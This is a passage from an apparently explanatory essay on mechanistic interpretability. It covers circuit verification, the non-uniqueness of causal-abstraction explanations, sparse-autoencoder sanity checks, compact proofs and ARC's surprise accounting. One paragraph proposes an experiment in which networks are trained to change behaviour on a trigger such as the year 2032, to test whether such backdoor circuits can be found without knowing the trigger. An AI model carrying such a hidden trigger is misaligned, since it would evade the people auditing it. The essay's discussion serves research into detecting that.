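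Exact verification of such networks is NP-hard, but with a limit of 45 seconds per query, the verifier settled all but 1% to 5% of the final checks. This is direct evidence that, at least over small regions, these small trained networks are typically easier to verify than the worst case.

The guarantee becomes less useful as the region grows. When the researchers let each pixel of a digit vary five times as much, the average search time rose from ten minutes to 28. The average circuit grew from 16 of the 31 neurons to 29, which is nearly the whole network and so explains very little. The digit network is also small, with only 10,479 parameters.

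A proof that a circuit is faithful doesn't show that it is small. Suppose a circuit has three parts, two of which cancel each other out. Removing only one of those two breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a part that works on its own. A search that removes one part at a time would keep all three. The paper proves that this can't happen if adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and it identifies guarantees that meet this condition.

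Under the same condition, researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks the network's behaviour. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, just as every sufficient reason must share a feature with each counterfactual. A faithful circuit therefore cannot be smaller than the smallest collection of parts that overlaps with all the known blocking sets.

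Finding that collection is another NP-complete problem, but existing solvers can often solve it. The researchers tried this on the digit network, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some runs, the circuit from the one-at-a-time search matched the lower limit in size, which proved it was the smallest. Trying every possible circuit would have required more than two billion checks. At about 20 seconds each, roughly the average in the digit experiment, that would take over a thousand years.

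### What faster searches give up

Researchers who study language models can't yet use such proofs, so they rely on searches without guarantees. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000 connections between its large components, such as attention heads. The agent removes connections until it decides to stop, and training rewards it for small circuits that preserve the behaviour being studied.

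Khadka trained the agent on twelve tasks, such as working out which of two people received a gift. The agent then used what it had learned to search for circuits for seven new tasks. Other methods start from scratch for each behaviour.

The agent does find parts of the network that matter. Ablating its circuits destroyed the behaviour almost completely, and random circuits of the same size didn't work. Where earlier researchers had identified the important components, the agent's circuits contained most or all of them.

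But passing these tests doesn't prove that a circuit is the smallest possible or that it works on other prompts. Khadka measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit's predictions match the full model's and 0 means they are no better than with every connection cut. For a task about simple logical arguments, the agent first returned a circuit of 1,175 connections that scored 0.826. After a little extra training on that task, it found one with 290 connections that scored 0.920. The first circuit had passed the tests even though it was at least four times as large as necessary.

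The search also starts by discarding all but the 3,000 connections that a quick estimate ranks highest, so a circuit can't include an important connection that the estimate ranked too low. Khadka generated only twenty pairs of prompts per task. Separate searches for each behaviour still find smaller circuits with less computation, so the main achievement is showing that an agent can learn a reusable way to search.

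### What would settle the question

There are proofs for networks with a few dozen parts, and unproven circuits for models with tens of thousands of connections. Neither shows how quickly the computation needed for exact answers grows with network size. The four networks in the verification experiments differ in task and design as well as size, so we can't infer a trend from them.

In a better experiment, researchers would train networks of many sizes on the same task, ask the same question about each, and time an exact solver. They would have to keep the range of inputs fixed, since widening it greatly increased both the time and the size of the circuit for digits. They could also run the solver on networks of the same size with shuffled weights, and on networks built from hard puzzles. If the time grew slowly with size for trained networks and exponentially for the puzzle networks, that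 would strongly support the optimists.

A theorem about some property that trained networks share would be stronger evidence. Adolfi and colleagues recommend looking for features of networks that stay small in practice, then proving that explanations can be found efficiently when those features are small. Their own results rule out some obvious candidates, including depth. Sparse connections may be a better candidate, but language models trained to have them differ from the ones most people use.

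The pessimists could also find much better evidence than the failure of today's methods. Suppose researchers use ordinary training to teach networks to change their behaviour when some trigger appears, such as the year 2032. Two teams then look for the responsible circuit, but only one knows the trigger. If that team always succeeded quickly while the other needed exponentially more time as the networks grew, this would show that the circuits exist but are hard to find without knowing the trigger.

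## Is there one mechanism to find?

Even with unlimited computing power, a search might find several explanations that pass every test but describe different mechanisms. If nearly any mechanism could pass, we would learn little about the network from a passing result. Philosophers debated a version of this problem much earlier, when they asked whether a rock or a wall could count as running almost any program.

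### Does a rock run every program?

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every simple computation. For example, a machine might go through the states A, B, A, B. The atoms in a rock are always moving, so over four seconds the rock passes through four different physical states. If we label the first and third of these "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the same sequence as the machine. Different labels would match it to a different machine. John Searle made a similar point in the early 1990s, suggesting that the molecules in a wall contain some pattern that matches a run of WordStar, an early word processor.

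David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such a translation covers only what the rock actually did, while an implementation must also get right the cases that didn't occur. A machine that runs a program would still have behaved correctly if it had started in another state or received another input. If the rock had been warmer, it would have passed through states that the translation doesn't cover.

Chalmers found that this requirement is still too weak. An object with little more than a clock, a dial and a record of its inputs can satisfy it, because a translation can assign any meaning to each combination of readings. He therefore also required separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the object.

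Causal abstraction compares interventions on an algorithm with interventions on a network, so it tests many situations that never actually occur. It may also require the network to have separate parts, depending on which translations between the algorithm and the network researchers allow.

### A lookup table that passes the test

Suppose that the lookup table for loans has a single internal value, the number of the applicant's row. Someone proposes that the program first checks whether the applicant's answers about income and debt differ, then approves if this formula is true:

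income AND (answers differ OR guarantor)

The formula gives the right decision for all eight applicants because someone with an income gives two different answers exactly when they have no debt. But the program never compares the two answers, so the proposal is wrong about the mechanism.

To test the proposal with interventions, we translate each row number into the proposed variables:

| Row | Income | Answers differ | Guarantor | Decision |
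|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | approve |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | approve |
| 4 | yes | no | no | reject |
| 5 | no | no | yes | reject |
| 6 | no | no | no | reject |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | reject |
| 8 | no | yes | no | reject |

Suppose the base is the applicant in row 4 and the source is the one in row 7. Copying "answers differ" from row 7 into row 4 gives an applicant with an income, differing answers and no guarantor, which is row 2. We therefore replace the program's 4 with a 2, and the program approves, as the proposed formula predicts. The program and the formula agree for all 64 pairs of base and source, because every combination of the three variables has its own row.

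A rival proposal scores just as well. It first checks whether the answers about debt and guarantor match, then approves if "income AND (answers match OR guarantor)" is true. The program makes neither proposal's comparison, but both get a perfect score because we made the comparisons ourselves when we wrote the translation. Chalmers's requirement that the parts be separate would exclude both proposals, since one number holds all three variables.

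This trick needs an internal value that identifies the applicant. It fails on network B, which runs the expanded formula. B's two units are both 0 for several different applicants, so no translation can recover which applicant the network was given.

### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. If researchers may use any reversible translation of each layer's values, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

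- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
- In every layer, there are some values that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption lets a translation recover the input from a layer's values, and so calculate any variable the algorithm needs. The third lets it handle interventions. Whatever output the algorithm predicts after a swap, some values in the layer produce that output, and the translation can map the swap to those values.

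These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost certainly satisfy the second if their values are not rounded. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

The theorem shows only that a translation exists. Constructing it requires perfect knowledge of the network and the inputs, so the researchers also tested whether ordinary training could find one. They used a network trained on Geiger and colleagues' task of comparing two pairs of objects. When they allowed only rotations, the proposed algorithm fitted the early layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network held its variables. They then allowed a more flexible translation, itself a small neural network that can run in reverse. The algorithm now fitted every layer nearly perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated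 where the variables were. Flexible translations even scored above 80% on a network with random weights.

Their other experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with versions saved throughout training. The task was to work out who receives a gift in sentences about two people. The proposed algorithm first checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible translation, this algorithm matched untrained models of every size on 100% of interventions. It also matched, less well, the trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

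An untrained model can't run an algorithm for a task it can't do, so the algorithm must have come from the translation. One translation's score fell sharply on names it had not seen in training, which was a sign of this. But other translations, including some for random networks, scored well on new examples, so a good score on new data doesn't rule out the problem.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

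In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many rival explanations without the extravagant translations that a critic could blame for the earlier results. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". The network was small enough for them to list the candidate explanations and test each one.

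They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its units as logical operations, such as AND, that fit the units' values. The circuits had an average of about 536 readings each, for a total of more than 45,000.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for units that could hold its intermediate values. They tried only two algorithms. Both scored 100% on interchange interventions, and they found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted.

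Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such place, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

The 159 placements are stronger evidence against a single mechanism than the 45,000 circuits are. The circuits only had to give the right outputs, and XOR has just four input combinations that could expose a mistake, whereas the placements passed intervention tests. Some of the placements may be duplicates, because a network can compute the same thing in two places. But duplication wouldn't explain why two different algorithms passed, unless the network ran both.

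Networks trained on harder tasks seem to have fewer possible explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell with each added operation up to four, then stopped changing significantly. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

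### What untrained networks look like

Interpretability researchers can compare a trained network with a random one, much as drug trials compare a drug with a placebo. If a method produces equally good explanations for both, its scores don't show that the explanations capture anything the trained network learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values as a combination of a few active features chosen from thousands of candidates. Another language model reads texts that activate a feature, describes what they have in common, and uses the description to judge which words in other texts activate the feature. The more often the model is right, the higher the feature's score.

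In the larger Pythia models, features from networks with random weights scored about as well as those from trained networks. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

The descriptions of the random networks may have been true. Each word normally enters a network with a fixed code, and random layers may preserve enough of it for a feature to respond to one particular word. "This feature responds to the word 'bank'" can therefore be true of a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, but not in random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

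A different control leaves the language model unchanged and makes the autoencoder partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of an autoencoder's components at random values, or let them move only a limited distance from a random start. On a language model with about 2 billion parameters, these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of whether editing features changes the model in the intended way, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

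The version with limited movement is an imperfect control, because it allowed each feature's direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. But the researchers also ran a test with known answers. They mixed 3,200 artificial features together and tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover them. In the more realistic version of this test, all four reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation, yet three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a layer's values well while using the wrong features.

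### Circuits that change with the prompts

If a behaviour has one circuit, two researchers who study it with slightly different examples should find roughly the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that small changes to the data or the search settings often produce very different circuits. This is partly because a component's measured importance varies greatly from one prompt to the next, even when it is calculated exactly. Fast search methods add approximation errors, and the cut-off for including a component can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in circuits.

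Better statistics can fix some of this. A popular search method changes one prompt into another in small steps and measures a component's influence at each step, giving every step equal weight. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead weights each step by how much the component's value changes during it. With this weighting, circuits from different samples of the same kind of prompt overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

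But rewording the prompts still changed the circuits. The researchers found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 small matches singular subjects with singular verbs. The sentences came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. If this is typical, a circuit found with one set of templates may not help predict or control the model on another set, and a task can have any number of templates.

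Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found something similar with addition problems. Sun sorted the problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, and measured how important each connection in the language model Gemma 2 2B was for each type. The types fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number belonged to a different family from those with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the answer. The model's accuracy also changed with the order, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

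In Sun's experiment, the disagreement between circuits seems to come from the model itself. A model that had learned one general procedure for addition should do equally well on 12 + 3456 and 3456 + 12. Gemma 2 2B instead seems to use several mechanisms, each of which may have a single correct explanation. The XOR network poses a deeper problem because its rival explanations cover the same network on the same inputs.

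Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, describe a way to guarantee some stability. They delete examples from a dataset at random, search for a circuit in what remains, and repeat this many times. A component enters the final circuit only if the searches include it consistently. If p is each example's chance of deletion and τ is the agreement required, then with high confidence no decision to include or exclude a component would change after up to r edits to the dataset, where

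r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For instance, when p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5, so adding, removing or replacing up to five examples could not change these decisions. The certified circuits were also smaller than ordinary ones, and some worked much better on unfamiliar images.

However, rewording a whole dataset takes far more than five edits. Stability also doesn't make an explanation true, because a search that returned the same arbitrary circuit every time would be stable.

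### Which translations should count?

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to restrict the translations. Many researchers allow only rotations, because they assume that networks store each variable along a straight direction in the space of a layer's values. A single number can't be rotated, so rotations don't help with the lookup table, and both false proposals fail. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the score with rotations stayed low at first and rose roughly as the model learned the task, as a good measure should.

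The restriction needs its own justification, though. There is evidence that networks store some concepts in more complicated ways, which a rotation would miss. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have performed part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to trust the simpler translations but can't formally justify doing so.

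Another option is to allow any translation but prefer simple ones. In network A, which runs the short formula, the translation has two entries: 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no". The translation for the lookup table has eight entries, as many as the table itself. But researchers haven't agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies extra complexity. They had the same unresolved debate about probes, small models used to read information out of a network's internal values. Counting units doesn't always help either. Méloux and colleagues found that size didn't single out one explanation of their networks, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account.

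Some competing explanations may differ only in wording. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. For example, one explanation of network A might use the variable "no debt OR guarantor" and another the variable "debt AND no guarantor". Each variable is the negation of the other, so any network that implements one explanation also implements the other, and we can count them as one. The short and expanded formulas are still different explanations, because network B implements only the expanded one.

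Sun and Toneva also give an algorithm that estimates whether two networks share an interpretation by comparing their internal representations, without anyone having to state the interpretation. This could reduce the number of apparent rivals, but translations would still have to be restricted. If every translation were allowed, all algorithms for a task would have the same implementations, and the short and expanded formulas would become equivalent.

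### Several explanations for several purposes

It may be a mistake to expect one explanation. Williams and colleagues criticise the idea that there is a single true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, so the best division may depend on the purpose.

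This is convincing for explanations at different levels, which can all be true together, but less so for two accounts of the same steps, such as the short and expanded formulas. An auditor who wants to predict decisions can use either formula, but the engineer in the pension example needs the one that the computer runs.

Trying to use an explanation can also show that it is false. The proposal that the lookup table compares the answers about income and debt passed all 64 interventions, but an engineer trying to change that comparison would find nothing in the program to edit. The interventions all went through the translation, whereas an edit changes the program directly. Researchers could likewise require that an explanation of a network let them predict the effects of changing particular weights.

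If two explanations also agreed about every possible edit, the choice between them might not matter in practice. Similarly, physicists have long used both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

### Is the ideal explanation unique?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view, that each network that generalises contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, expressed in terms of the structure it has learned.

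Their argument adapts a famous one from the philosophy of science, which Putnam also championed. Scientific theories accurately predict new phenomena, which would be a miracle if the theories were badly wrong, so they are probably close to the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice. First, neural networks predict new data extremely well, so their internal representations probably correspond to real features of the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation accurately predicts a network's internal values at every layer, and interventions confirm what those values represent, the explanation is probably close to the ideal one.

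They then conclude that the ideal explanation is unique, but their argument doesn't establish this. An explanation's success is evidence that it is close to the truth only if badly mistaken explanations would usually fail. Two different algorithms got perfect scores on the XOR network, so a perfect score doesn't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several theories and we can't tell from their success which to believe.

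Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a network's values to carry information about a feature, to affect the network's behaviour through that information, and to cause errors when someone inserts the wrong information. If any translation is allowed, the row number in the lookup table meets all three conditions for the feature "answers differ".

Someone who thinks there is one mechanism to find could reply that the lookup table and the XOR network don't generalise, because they cover every possible input. Rival explanations might disappear in a network that has to handle new inputs. Two results suggest this: small networks had fewer explanations as they learned more operations, and a flexible translation failed on new names. But the digit-recognition network had thousands of working circuits in its last layers, although those circuits only had to reproduce outputs.

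The idea that there is one mechanism to find is also in some tension with a remark that Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse. The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob said that a neural network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision. At the finest scale, the full record of a network's computation is unique, but too detailed to be the explanation they want. At any coarser scale, someone has to decide which details to leave out, and different choices could give different explanations. Their argument gives some reason to believe an explanation that keeps predicting correctly in new cases, but it doesn't show that only one explanation can do so.

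## How short can an explanation be and still be true of the model?

A perfect explanation can't be shorter than the shortest program that computes the same function, but nobody can calculate how long that program is for a large network. For very small networks, researchers can write several explanations of different lengths and measure how much accuracy each one loses.

### Proofs about finding the largest number

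In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 17 million, few enough to run a network on all of them. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

Each network gives every number in the list a share of its attention, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its share relative to the others by about 3.4. The network then copies the numbers it attends to. In the list 10, 49, 20, 50, for example, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 50.

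The researchers used this explanation to write computer-assisted proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. A good explanation should make the proof shorter without lowering the figure much. They tried 102 ways of writing the proof, including these three:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
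| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every list and uses no understanding of it. It leaves about a billion values unexplained, because the network scores each of 64 possible answers for each of 17 million lists.

The cubic proof relies on the network averaging the contributions of the numbers it attends to. If the largest number beats each smaller number separately, it also beats any mixture of them. So the proof only needs to check lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number (which the network treats differently) and one other. There are at most 64³ such combinations, or about 262,000. The proof also assumes the worst-case order of the numbers, so it counts some lists as failures even though the network gets them right.

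This proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the advantage grows with the length of the list. Adding a fifth number would multiply the computation by about 80 for brute force and by about 1.6 for the cubic proof.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three values. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so a proof can group them and assume they have the worst possible effect. These proofs need nearly everything the researchers know about the mechanism, and the guarantee still falls to 70%.

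Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs of the same length. The guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the simple description of attention more closely, as expected if the proofs measure how faithful an explanation is. But the proofs led to no major new insights, and they couldn't find a computationally efficient way to check the part of the network that copies numbers.

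### Why small errors add up

Most of the fall from 95% to 70% comes from having to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so it doesn't mean that the explanation is wrong about a quarter of the lists.

Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to the right answer's score when the last number is odd and subtracts 5 when it is even, while another part does the reverse, so the two effects always cancel. A proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for −5 from both, a total of −10, although no number is both odd and even. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss of information by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other. Without this step, the guarantee drops from 70% to 35% for about the same amount of computation.

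A similar problem affects attention, which the networks calculate by multiplying four matrices, or grids of numbers. The product has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole product with that pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but the proof would then have to allow for the worst way the four small errors could combine. This allowance is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting guarantee is worthless.

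Deeper networks make this worse. If each of 100 steps can be off by 1% in either direction and the errors are unrelated, the result is typically off by about 10%. If every step is 1% too high, the result is 170% too high, and a proof has to allow for this unless someone can rule it out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

### Later proofs

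The networks that find the largest number contain no multilayer perceptron, a component of most transformers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to this component. The main network in the paper adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 makes 2. Earlier researchers had described the perceptron's inputs and outputs, but they had checked this description by trying every input and had not explained how the perceptron works.

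Yip and colleagues found that the perceptron estimates the area under a curve. Each of its 512 neurons contributes one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate this integral, with φ running from −π to π:

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network has learned. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

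Estimating an area with rectangles is a standard problem in calculus, and mathematicians know how to limit the error. This let the researchers prove a meaningful bound from the weights without running the perceptron on all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to judge between rival explanations. They studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, for which two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms. One team had tested its proposal with interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network that the proposal could not fit.

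The proofs distinguished more clearly between explanations. A proof based on that team's proposal could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks tested. Wu and colleagues then found structure that both teams had missed. A proof based on this structure guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as brute force.

For about half of the networks, even the new proof guaranteed nothing. The researchers examined these networks and found that many do depart from the new explanation. But a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because whoever wrote it may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

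These guarantees hold even if the explanation is false. A false explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy. An auditor could therefore use an explanation from an untrusted developer, which isn't possible with the explanations that ARC hopes to produce during training. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations in general, because the proofs measure accuracy and simplicity together.

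So far, though, the method has worked only on tiny networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the main bottleneck. It proposes deriving proofs from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses the same features across several layers.

### Counting surprise

ARC funded the work of Gross and colleagues, but its researchers don't expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every possible interaction between a network's parts, and that proving things are unrelated is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect this because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common.

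ARC's alternative is to assume that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the networks that find the largest number, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. Such an estimate comes with no guarantee, so ARC needed another way to judge the explanation behind it. It uses surprise, measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a coin landing heads has one bit. The formula is

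total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the facts the explanation must take from the model without explaining why they hold. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows those facts.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight yes/no inputs and outputs "yes" for all 256 combinations of them. With no explanation, each output looks like a coin toss, which gives 256 bits. Three successive discoveries reduce the total:

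| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "yes" for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR gate makes the circuit's behaviour much less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to record and saves almost exactly 15, so it looks worthless by itself. Combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, however, it shows that the bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One half therefore always outputs "yes", so the last gate does too.

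A partial explanation can thus be real progress even if it barely changes the total surprise. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table of those facts may have the lowest total surprise of any explanation.

ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by comparing the explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. Someone who tries 1,024 random networks and keeps the best has applied ten bits of selection. If the total surprise is no higher than the selection applied, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

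### A network with ten weights

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One family of these networks learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Matolcsi and Christiano both consider this kind of purely mathematical task a good test of ARC's plan.

The smallest of these networks that ARC describes in detail has ten weights. It reads two numbers, x and then y, so the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. After a rescaling that doesn't affect its answers, the network computes

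p = max(0, x)
q = max(0, −x)
P = max(0, y − a·p + b·q)
Q = max(0, c·p − d·q − y)

It picks the first position if s·P is greater than t·Q and the second if s·P is less. The constants a, b, c, d, s and t are all positive.

If they were all 1, P would equal max(0, y − x) and Q would equal max(0, x − y), so the network would always be right. With x = 3 and y = 5, for example, P is 2 and Q is 0, so it picks the first position, where the 3 is.

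Training found only an approximation of this. In the trained network, a and d are at most 1, while b and c are at least 1. When x is positive, there are three cases:

- If y is less than a·x, only Q is above zero. The network picks the second position, which is correct.
- If y is more than c·x, only P is above zero. The network picks the first position, which is also correct.
- If y is in between, both are above zero, and the answer depends on which of s·P and t·Q is greater.

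A negative x gives three similar cases, so there are six regions. The network makes mistakes only in the two middle regions, where x and y are close. There, it effectively compares A·x with B·y, where A and B are combinations of its weights. It would make no mistakes if A equalled B, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

To turn this into an error rate, plot each pair (x, y) as a point. The network should change its answer exactly at the diagonal line x = y. Its actual boundary is off by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each middle region. The test inputs follow a bell curve, which makes every direction from the centre equally likely, and a full circle is 2π radians. The error rate is therefore about

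2 × (1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs, whereas deducing it takes a handful of calculations.

ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of a, b, c and d is above or below 1.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions.
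- 22 bits for the two near-equalities in the middle regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC considers it plausible that training applied about this much selection, since the network could hardly have become so accurate without nearly equal coefficients. ARC's researchers are therefore fairly comfortable saying that they fully understand the network.

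The 4 bits may be unnecessary, because the comparisons in the outer regions follow from whether a, b, c and d are above or below 1. Leaving them out would reduce the total from 40 bits to 36. Both totals are far below the 320 bits that ten weights take up at the common precision of 32 bits each.

### From 32 weights to 432

The next network ARC describes reads three numbers, has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. Even in a network this small, checking every region separately would be too laborious to count as a good explanation. ARC's researchers instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle several regions at once. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and they believe they more or less fully understand the network. They also learned enough to build by hand a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

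The third network reads ten numbers, has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC looked for units with recognisable roles. One unit approximately holds the largest number before the latest one. Another holds how much the latest number raises that maximum.

Other units track what the maximum would be if one recent number were missing. These values help identify the second-largest number, which becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 7 and 9, and the smallest of these, 7, is the second-largest number.

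ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand, with 99% accuracy. But the trained network has 16 units, and ARC found clear roles for only five. Most of the others have many strong connections, and small errors in ARC's descriptions matter more for units that depend on several others. Knowing a good way to do the task didn't show ARC how the trained network does it, just as the short loan formula doesn't show which formula the lender's computer runs.

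The Alignment Research Center (ARC) challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. Nobody appears to have succeeded. People who took up the challenge online have described more of the units, but they haven't turned these descriptions into an adequate estimate. When ARC launched its contest on random networks in mid-2026, it still called such estimation for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models".

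### Starting from the top

ARC concludes that researchers must be able to understand networks with a few hundred weights fairly easily before they can hope to fully understand a large language model. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had already recommended that researchers stop trying to build explanations up from neurons and circuits, and study higher-level properties first.

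They also argue that if a paragraph could capture an advanced model's behaviour, the model would probably be much larger than it needs to be, since it takes up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. Like the theorems about length, this argument has little force against a short explanation of one behaviour, such as why a label stuck on an apple can mislead CLIP.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compression keeps the main patterns and loses the unusual cases, where risks often arise. The proofs about the largest number partly support this, since shorter proofs guaranteed less. But the same objection applies to high-level explanations, which leave out even more detail.

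They then point to the field's record:

- One popular type of heat map barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different collection of sentences.
- DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla does one task. The components they found worked less well after a slight change in the task's format.

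In small networks, researchers have rebuilt a curve detector by hand and proved that some explanations account for nearly all of a network's accuracy. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which is too harsh for small networks but more reasonable for large language models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Its users look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott take as evidence that the overall organisation matters more than individual components.

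Explaining a neural network while ignoring its details has been compared to meteorology. Meteorologists can ignore single molecules because physicists know how molecular motion averages out into temperature and pressure. There is no comparable theory for neural networks, so researchers who ignore the details can't yet know when those details will matter.

### Useful simplifications

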